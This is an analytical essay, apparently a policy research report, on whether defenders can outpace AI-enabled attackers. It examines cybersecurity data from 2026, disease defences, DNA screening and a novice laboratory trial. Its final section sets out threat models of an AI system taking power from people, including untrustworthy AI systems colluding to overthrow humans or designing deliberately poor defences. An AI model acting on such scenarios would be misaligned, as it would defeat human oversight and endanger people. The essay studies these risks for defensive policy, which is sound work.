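Buterin argues that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal, because strong defences in others can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, for instance, but this did not make every kind of warfare favour the attacker. The argument works when an attacker must win in several fields, as an invading army must. It is weak for attacks that need only one success, because a secure computer network does nothing to stop a biological virus after its release.

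In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI transforms the world's industry by 2030. Buterin's other reply is that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories and solar farms that quickly, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by the same date. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which AI speeds up attackers but not defenders. But it holds only if an AI nearly as capable as the strongest works for the defenders, and people let it install the equipment in time. It also doesn't help if attackers can cause a catastrophe before AI has sped up industry.

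Pilz and colleagues keep defence as the general rule but accept that it may not work in some fields. If a capability clearly favours attackers, they want governments to act early to limit its spread. They also recommend controls on what an attacker needs besides AI, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. These controls can work even when everyone has the knowledge.

Toner agrees that a single attack using AI could kill thousands or millions of people, but a strategy that may fail can still be the better choice. Her case for adaptation overcomes MIRI's objection only for capabilities that already exist.

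Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive misuse, economic disruption and war involving AI. They think the greater danger is AI systems permanently taking power from people, because nobody could recover from that. Their case against relying on defence is therefore strongest for this last danger, and people who doubt that danger have less reason to reject defence against the other threats.

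### Why fast spread weakens the case for defence

Evidence that capabilities spread quickly supports step 4 of the argument but makes step 6 harder to believe. A shorter lag reduces *L*, which leaves less time to prepare, and wider access increases the number of people who might attempt an attack. If attempts increase tenfold, defences must fail about a tenth as often to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

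Whether a defence is ready in time can depend on how fast small groups catch up. In the earlier worked example, a small group needed 7.8 years to afford its own version of a frontier model if the compute needed fell 3× a year, and 3.1 years if it fell 16×. A defence that took five years to put in place would be ready in the first case and almost two years late in the second. Anyone who argues from the faster rate that control is hopeless must therefore accept that this defence would also come too late. If somebody publishes an equally capable model, the group waits only four to seven months, and the defence would be years late at either rate.

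In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action against threats that use AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands. If Uren is right, organisations have a strong reason to strengthen their defences quickly, but the agencies' warning is not evidence that organisations will do so in time.

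Supporters of defence can still argue that spread helps defenders more than attackers, and Commey shows when this could be true. If a state or a rich criminal group would soon get a capable model anyway, publishing one gives it little extra. A small hospital that had no other way to get such a model gains much more. But publishing also helps many casual attackers who could not have stolen or copied a model themselves. Whether defenders gain overall depends on how many of them use the model and how much harm these attackers do.

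A supporter could also argue that warnings will come early enough to make up for a short lag. That is possible for capabilities that researchers have watched for years, as they have with biological weapons. But a warning helps only if people act on it, and officials may not spend much on a danger that no model yet poses.

### Using delay to build defences

Limits on AI can give defenders some of the time they need. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway. About 27 percent of climate finance goes to such preparation. They recommend that companies release frontier AI models in stages, so that society has longer to adapt. Better defences can also reduce the need for restrictions. Blocking a model's answers about viruses may hinder terrorists, but it also hinders students and scientists, and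 a well-protected society could block less.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much limits on copying could delay a follower. In his illustrative case, halving the rate at which a follower learns from a halted leader adds 2.9 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up. That gain is small, but it is about half the usual lag of open-weight models and would be enough to finish a defence that was nearly ready. For a capability that no one has reached, a halt adds its whole length to the buffer.

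More time is useful only if people work harder than they otherwise would. Buterin's case for a soft pause is that a year of wartime effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's strict "zero Covid" policy as a warning. It kept the virus out for about two years, but many older people remained unvaccinated and the Chinese vaccines were weaker than Western ones, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

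Ee and Kraprayoon note that holding back frontier models also delays their benefits, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it harder to check what developers claim. Commey adds that restrictions can delay defenders longer than attackers. In his baseline case, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model after about 13 months on average, while ordinary defenders take 17. A pause in training avoids this problem, since neither side can get a model that nobody has built.

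## Whether defenders kept ahead in cybersecurity

Step 6 had its first large practical test in 2026, in computer security. When AI companies found that their newest models were very good at hacking, they let selected defenders use them before the public could. The defenders were supposed to find and repair flaws in their own software, so that attackers would have fewer to exploit once comparable models became widely available. In terms of the timing condition, the plan was to use the lag before a capability spreads to make these repairs.

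To defend software, somebody has to find a flaw, somebody has to write a patch, and the people who run the software have to install it. An attacker needs an unpatched machine and an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Announcing a flaw tells attackers where to look, so finding more flaws can make people less safe if patching does not keep up.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, received the Mythos Preview model to check their own and open-source software. Many had already been using it for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access at the launch. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic added about 150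 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said it would pay for up to $100 million of the participants' use of its models and give $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Chinese and Russian companies could not take part because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access in the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models, with safeguards adapted to work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, which will also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools meant to automate the whole repair process as well as the search for flaws.

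Defenders kept ahead in one early case. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest to break into popular software, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, which suggests that several contestants had been relying on the same flaw.

### How many more flaws the defenders found

Companies disclosed many more serious flaws after Glasswing began. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted high-severity and critical flaws at 21 large organisations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. These counts do not show how much of the rise Mythos caused.

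Mosk tried to measure that by comparing the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese technology firms, none of which could join. He counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public in each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and estimated

log(1 + *N*) = firm + month + *β* × access,

where *N* is the number of flaws. The firm term accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the month term for anything that affected all of them at once. That leaves *β* to measure how much faster disclosures grew at the firms with access. Mosk's estimate of *β* is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so those firms disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than they would have if they had followed the same path as the Chinese firms. For each firm this meant about 36 extra flaws a month, compared with 29 a month before.

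Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not mostly trivial. The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32, the most direct sign that access to the model mattered. But those teams account for only about a third of the rise, because reports from outsiders roughly tripled. Most outsiders had only public models, so other AI tools or more intensive searching probably caused part of the increase.

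The result also depends on the comparison. Against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40 percent and only marginally significant by the usual test. That comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The effect measured against the Chinese firms was also smaller at first, roughly 27 percent in the first month and 68 percent in the second, and grew later. The two headline figures therefore differ less than they seem to. The lower one may still be the better estimate of what Mythos added, since the 26 firms could use other American models and the Chinese firms could not.

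Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which are among the world's largest software makers, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different laws. Mosk found no sign that those laws or their enforcement had changed, and a test with the launch date moved back a year showed no effect. His data cannot show how many flaws remain, so twice as many disclosures could mean that the firms have fixed nearly all their flaws or very few.

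#### Whether the claims for Mythos were exaggerated

Epoch AI's June review separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI considered this a real jump.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The best models had nearly reached the top score on every benchmark it knew of for this, and companies had also started spending far more on the search. The start-up AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised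 four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws were serious, which save time for the people who check the reports.

Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be an "actual disaster". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had exaggerated the model's abilities at 50/50. UK AISI found that Mythos could break into poorly secured systems, but had not yet tested it on networks with active defenders.

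Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them counts somewhat against step 6, because the clearest improvement was in exploitation, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, but they could already find many flaws with older models if they were willing to pay for the search.

### Whether attackers had less to work with

At the firms with access, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4 percent before the launch. Mosk presents this as good news for defenders, but he also found that the number of exploited flaws did not change. Before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws a month in the 13 firms' products within three months of disclosure. When the firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, that was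 1.7 percent of them. A two-thirds rise in disclosures would lower the share to about 1 percent even if defenders prevented no attacks.

Attackers were therefore not using the extra flaws, at least at first. This is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did, but it does not show that attackers are running out of flaws to exploit. Mosk points out that attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's attacks before the launch. His data could also miss a moderate change in either direction, though they rule out a doubling. They cover only flaws published by August, before an open-weight model came close to Mythos.

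The software industry as a whole fared worse. Google's threat intelligence group found that monthly disclosures of software flaws had more than doubled since the start of 2026 and warned that the number of exploited flaws was rising in a similar way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. The 13 firms are among the richest defenders, so their results may not be typical.

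Published exploits for the firms' products did increase roughly in line with disclosures, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and choose the most promising targets. If that kept the number of attacks steady, AI agents could remove the limit by doing the attackers' work.

### Writing the patches

Vendors did not slow down under the load, as far as anyone can measure. The Zero Day Initiative passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when they ship a fix. By its records, the Glasswing vendors were no slower after the launch, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Before the launch, they fixed only 28 percent of these flaws within 90 days. The organisations that package Linux for users kept shipping fixes at their usual pace, a median of one day after disclosure.

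However, these figures include only repaired or publicly disclosed flaws. Anthropic said in May that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms comes to about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take more than 20 months, although the two counts may not cover the same organisations.

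OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research and announced on 5 November 2026, shows the backlog more clearly. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), a Mozilla engineer said that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser. Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the flaws when the German site Hardwareluxx reported on them.

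OpenAI also ran the model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* give the results at each stage.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected | 2,308 |
| Reproduced | 1,724 |
| Exploited successfully, after merging duplicates | 948 |
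| Previously unknown, among those 948 | 588 |
| Critical, and reported with a proposed patch | 304 |
| Repaired in the main version of Linux ten days later | 61 |

Another 43 patches were waiting to be added to the code. The search cost about $1.21 million in computing, or roughly $1,300 for each exploitable flaw. An attacker could use these flaws only after getting some access to the machine by other means. The remaining 360 exploitable flaws in the table were apparently already known but still in the code.

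All these figures come from OpenAI, and few outsiders have verified them. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that the software's owners had patched every flaw, which conflicts with the count after ten days. Linux developers have to check an AI's patch before they accept it, because a mistake in the kernel can affect a huge number of machines. They may be keeping up, though. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true".

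### Black October and the installation of patches

In mid-October, a series of serious flaws and breaches became public within about a week, and people online began calling it "Black October". *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security firm Hacktron, tracked the five main incidents.

| Software or company | Repair available | First known attack |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language that runs many websites | 21 October | 17 October |
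| Brotli, Google's data-compression software | 21 October | By 26 October |
| Plex, a media server for homes | Early August | 17 October, a day after a public write-up |
| GitLab, which hosts software projects | 21 October | None reported |
| eMudhra, which issued certificates that identify websites | Browsers began blocking stolen or weak keys on 17 October | None confirmed |

Defenders had an ample buffer only with Plex, and many did not use it. The repair had been available for more than two months, but people often run Plex on home machines that they rarely update. The buffer for PHP was negative, because somebody tried to exploit the flaws four days before they became public. Researchers had found them with AI's help, according to International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert*, and it is unclear how the attacker learned the details. Some European governments took websites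 offline while they installed the repair. Attackers used the flaws to take over 24 firewalls in four countries, including two that belonged to an organisation linked to the American government.

Google makes Brotli and was a launch partner in Glasswing, yet the critical flaw in Brotli became public six months after the launch. Early access to a strong model did not guarantee that a company would find every serious flaw in its own code in time, which is a reason for caution about the plan behind Glasswing.

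The best figures on installing repairs concern PHP. The security company Wiz, which Google owns, found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67 percent in the first week. But nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one, and a single missed machine can leave an organisation open to attack. Many organisations did not know they were running PHP, because it was inside a firewall or another product. On 28 October, a week after the repair appeared, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable, listed 144 as fixed and was still investigating 354.

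Careful organisations also made mistakes. Alpine Linux, which was attacked through an earlier GitLab flaw, first installed the wrong version. It then installed the right one, but its copy of GitLab used a standard component that the fix did not cover. Alpine found no evidence that the attacker had got in but could not rule it out, so it rebuilt the system and replaced its passwords and secret keys.

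Sometimes installing every available patch did not keep attackers out. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reported that in early October an attacker broke into a fully patched device that companies use for remote access. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to patch one of the flaws involved, but another had no patch yet.

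#### The strain on responders

Reuters surveyed 16 companies that help victims of hacking, sell security software or insure against attacks. Most reported large increases in October, many of 30 to 100 percent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Cisco's incidents were more than double its average for the year. Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. That day hackers also stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though Reuters does not say what part AI played.

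Among other companies, Sophos and Huntress handled about as many incidents as in October 2025, while Rapid7 had 41 percent more but no increase in severe ones. The companies used different baselines, and all of them sell protection or help, so the survey shows that demand for responders rose but not by exactly how much. Criminals seemed short of capacity too. When one victim tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back later.

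### How much harm came from open-weight models

Neither Reuters nor Hacktron traced a measurable share of October's harm to open-weight models. The experts Reuters surveyed blamed freely available tools that let an AI model carry out long operations with little supervision, but those tools can also run closed models. Investigators found signs of tools built with AI's help on the server used in the firewall attacks, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. When Hacktron had AI models try to adapt the PHP exploit to new targets, frontier models succeeded in hours and the open models it tested failed, though Hacktron expects this gap to narrow.

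This is weak evidence that open models did little harm. Investigators can usually detect a privately run model only by finding traces of it on the attacker's machines, and the attacks on Taiwanese government websites show that hackers use such models. The timing does not settle the question either. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model closest to Mythos, had been available for several weeks before the October wave, but so had newer closed models. Researchers on the defenders' side also found some of the flaws.

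Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued shortly before that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos and that little had changed in the month after its release.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word, because he now expected the industry to need an expensive change in how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than disaster. He noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that the disruption had mostly affected companies running large digital products and had not brought down public infrastructure.

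Lambert's evidence from October could equally show that the defenders' head start was useful, because GLM-5.3 arrived after large companies had spent months repairing their software with Mythos. Even if its release did little harm, a leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before that work was done.

### Whether access limits handicap defenders

Some security researchers complain that restricted access leaves them worse off than criminals, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The complaint, which The Vanguard USA relayed from TechCrunch, concerned Daybreak Blue, the tier meant for most defenders. OpenAI's own testing gives the complaint some support. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of a set of exploit-writing tasks, while GPT-6 Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix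 Security Flaws* (2026).

Defenders can find flaws and check patches without writing exploits, but exploits can help them decide which of a thousand warnings to deal with first by showing which ones an attacker could really use. In the Vals test, an open-weight model came fairly close to one of OpenAI's restricted models at a fraction of the cost, so refusing requests for exploits probably hinders honest users more than determined attackers.

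The restrictions also seem to have changed where outsiders look for flaws. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Part of the drop may continue an earlier trend. If the shift is real, the researchers Mythos displaced gave some protection to companies without it, but Chinese and Russian firms still could not use the model themselves.

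OpenAI is trying to widen access without publishing its strongest model. It plans to open GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers and has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money. This might reach hospitals and water companies, which were not represented among Glasswing's first partners, but they will also need staff who can install the fixes.

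### What the year says about timing

By one measure, an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos about five months after Glasswing began. That was enough time for a company to find and fix a flaw in its own program and send the patch to users, and it would often be enough for users to install it too. If half of the organisations still vulnerable installed a patch each week, fewer than 1 percent would remain vulnerable after seven weeks. But those seven weeks start only once the patch exists, and new flaws kept appearing all year.

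Each stronger model also gives defenders more flaws to fix. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 with the same testing system. Curl's experience suggests that defenders may eventually find most of the flaws that models of a given strength can find, but Firefox's shows that a better model can then find more. How long defenders have to fix the new flaws depends on how soon attackers get a model that can find them. If models stopped improving, defenders might eventually fix all the flaws that existing models can find.

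For large software companies, the timing condition held reasonably well through the summer. It often failed for the people who had to install patches, and faster discovery made their work harder. AI can write a patch in minutes, but it did not help an owner who did not know that their firewall contained PHP.

Computer security also suits this kind of defence unusually well. A company can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, and a victim can usually rebuild a system. The 13 Glasswing firms stayed in business while attackers exploited six or seven flaws a month in their products. A defence against a contagious disease cannot fail that often, and nobody can repair people's bodies remotely as a company can repair software.

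## Where defence is hardest: engineered disease and AI takeover

Advocates of a halt base their case against defence mainly on engineered disease and AI systems taking power from people. Takeover is their main reason for wanting a halt, but Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also make misuse harder, so people who doubt the danger of takeover might still support one.

### Why defences against disease are slow

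Unlike software patches, most defences against an epidemic are physical, and somebody has to make, pay for, install and maintain each one. Filters and ultraviolet lamps clean the air only in rooms that have them. A vaccine works only after a factory has made the doses and people have agreed to take them. Toner's suggestions for using the adaptation buffer include broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and vaccine factories that can expand quickly, though she stresses that she is not an expert in biology. Such projects would take longer than a few weeks.

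Whoever pays for a defence often gets only part of the benefit. A school that buys air filters pays the whole bill, but the filters also protect its pupils' grandparents and neighbours. This may be why people are slow to adopt even cheap measures. Buterin said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, that everyone agreed in theory about filtering indoor air but that he saw little effort to do it everywhere. He thought the Covid vaccine programmes had stalled too. He said many useful measures needed no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most.

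Unlike patches, physical defences also work without defenders having to discover each threat first. A good filter removes a new virus as effectively as a familiar one. Cleaner air reduces ordinary illness too, which gives people a reason to pay for it even if no attack comes.

### Buterin's estimate

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin estimated the combined effect of such measures. He suggested that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases 4-fold, telling infected people at once to stay at home might cut it another 3-fold, and strengthening the immune system in the nose and lungs might cut it a further 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and Buterin put the total at "perhaps 10-20x".

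The *basic reproduction number*, *R*₀, is the average number of people that one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if measures push this number below 1. Buterin concluded that his three measures would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. But the usual estimate of *R*₀ for measles is 12 to 18, so a 10-fold cut would not stop it and an 18-fold cut would barely stop it.

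The estimate also states no adoption rate, and the result depends heavily on one. Suppose that a share *a* of people and places adopts each measure, independently of the others. The fraction of transmission that remains is then

(1 − ¾*a*) × (1 − ⅔*a*) × (1 − ⅓*a*).

The table applies this to a disease with an *R*₀ of 18, the figure Buterin gave an imaginary plague in his interview, and to one with an *R*₀ of 3.

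| Share adopting each measure | Cut in transmission | New infections per patient, *R*₀ = 18 | New infections per patient, *R*₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18× | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 11× | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 7.3× | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.9× | 6.3 | Just over 1 |
| 25% | 1.6× | 11 | 1.9 |

Adoption by half the population almost ends the outbreak of the less contagious disease. Even 90 percent is too little against the more contagious one, though slower spread would give people more time to make a vaccine. The formula also rests on optimistic assumptions about adoption. If the same half of the population adopted all three measures and the other half adopted none, the cut would be only 1.9-fold. If adoption differed by country, the disease would spread at full speed wherever the measures were missing.

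The 3-fold cut from early detection depends on behaviour as well as equipment. People would have to test themselves constantly, believe the result and be able to afford to stay at home. Buterin himself said that by 2022 many people were tired of Covid restrictions and wanted their ordinary lives back.

Buterin agrees that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. His case for them depends on AI speeding up defenders as well as attackers. He also says his argument about disease does not cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The estimate therefore shows that strong defence against airborne disease is conceivable, but not that people would have it in time.

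Detecting an outbreak early may be easier, because a city can monitor its sewage for unusual pathogens without asking residents to do anything. In the interview, Buterin guessed that better analysis of public information, such as social media posts about illness, might have revealed Covid a month earlier. If infections doubled every five days, a month's extra warning would let officials respond when there were one sixty-fourth as many infections, though it would help only if they acted on it.

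### Screening orders for DNA

Screening acts earlier, by making an attack harder to attempt. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Until late 2026, the American government left these checks to voluntary guidance. Gammack, the head of a DNA supplier, wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies already screen, but may lose orders to companies that skip the checks.

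In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a post by one of the think tanks that organised the letter.

The White House issued a binding DNA screening policy on 5 November, 15 months after its own deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the laboratory machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every customer, use screening software NIST has tested, and keep records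 for at least eight years. New machines must refuse jobs the software has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that the Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027 and give the department a year to write the rules, so the rules might not exist until 2028.

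Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy but did not think it was enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money for its part of the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and described screening as one tool among many. She wanted more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which suggests that these slower defences still lacked money two years after Buterin's interview.

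Other governments are working on similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She also expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers, who may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill, according to a briefing from an American advocacy group (ARI, 2026). Until most suppliers everywhere have to screen, the checks will stop careless or poorly informed attackers more reliably than determined ones.

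### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

These defences may already be late, depending on how much AI helps an attacker. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, and open models followed within four to seven months, open models reached that level before the November policy appeared. But a company's tests of what a model knows do not show what a novice can do with its advice.

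Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model the production of a virus.

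Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with no benefit and with a substantial one.

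So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also left out steps that could make a real attack harder, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory. But it may have understated how much AI would help an attacker with more practice or more time. Participants had only four hours' training in using the models, and four in ten never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

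The largest limitation is that the participants used models from mid-2025, and frontier models have advanced a long way since. According to an article summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a July 2026 digest of biosecurity news, anyone trying to develop a bioweapon with AI still faced plenty of hurdles. One expert in the article expected the situation to be much riskier a year later unless somebody intervened.

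The trial weakens the claim that AI had made this kind of attack easy by 2025. If the 1.4-fold estimate applied to real attempts, defences would have to fail about 30 percent less often to keep the number of successful attacks the same. But AI might persuade more people to try, and no laboratory trial can measure that.

### When the attacker is the AI system

When a person misuses a model, defenders can often get an equally good one first. But an AI system that tried to take power might be the most capable system in existence, and defenders would then have only weaker tools or tools designed by that system.

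Takeover also shortens the adaptation buffer. An AI system has its capabilities as soon as its developer finishes training it, so defenders gain no time from the lag before a capability spreads. They have only the warning they get beforehand and any delay people impose on building the system. Toner excludes takeover from her case for adaptation.

Buterin replies that this situation arises only if one system gets far ahead of the others. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the leader's abilities grow enormously in this scenario while everyone else's defences barely change.

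His defences work only if local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, the AI cannot disable everyone's computer defences at once, and it does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To meet the last condition, he would give people AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, so that a person facing a superhuman persuader would have an adviser almost as capable. He also thinks defences could be useful without guaranteeing victory, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

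#### Replies to Buterin

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted that defenders could foil any particular plan if a friendly AI of similar strength helped them, but doubted that such an AI would exist. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make AI systems reliably loyal, so the adviser on a person's device would be no more trustworthy than the system it was supposed to guard against.

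He also expected power to concentrate. The leading company would buy, join or defeat its competitors, and its own AI systems would then design most of the new technology, including the defences. Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that those systems could fail to produce any defence that would stop a takeover, or could produce a poor one. He added that having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might have similar faults.

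Kokotajlo thought that even a six-month lead was probably too much for a friendly rival to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was speeding up its own development. But at least one of them would need trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work this takes to set a company back by more than three months. On his estimates, a company that did this work would usually be too far behind to help.

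Present lags are close to his thresholds, but the same lag in months can mean a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who took a more hopeful view, replied that a takeover might need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, in which case a six-month delay would matter little. That is a good answer if the attacker needs factories and robots, but a weaker one if a system can win with a disease or by persuading people, since neither needs much construction.

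Commenters also disagreed about whether several untrustworthy AI systems would keep each other in check. Lukas Finnveden thought they would probably cooperate to overthrow people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them would not side with people and expose the rest. Finnveden doubted that people would offer it enough to do so. Nobody has evidence about how such systems would behave, so a defence that depends on their rivalry is risky.

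Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's conditions might prevent a sudden, complete victory for the AI, but he didn't think they would prevent a slower defeat. Even if France protected its power grid from every hacker, it would still have to withstand the robot armies of an AI that controlled American and Chinese industry. Like Buterin, he generally preferred protecting potential victims to hunting for attackers, but he thought this was not always possible. Societies, for example, stop murderers with police because they cannot give everyone body armour. He thought people had to make sure that the most powerful AI systems were trustworthy, and that weaker ones mattered less.

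Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, objected that people rarely build defences before they need them. He asked why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and noted that Covid had not led governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The second example is now partly out of date, because in July 2026 the American government barred federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But it acted more than six years after the pandemic began, and some of this research can still get funding after a special review. Project Glasswing is a better counterexample, because companies there used a strong model for defence before attackers had an equivalent.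 However, a trusted company controlled that model, which would no longer be true in an AI takeover.

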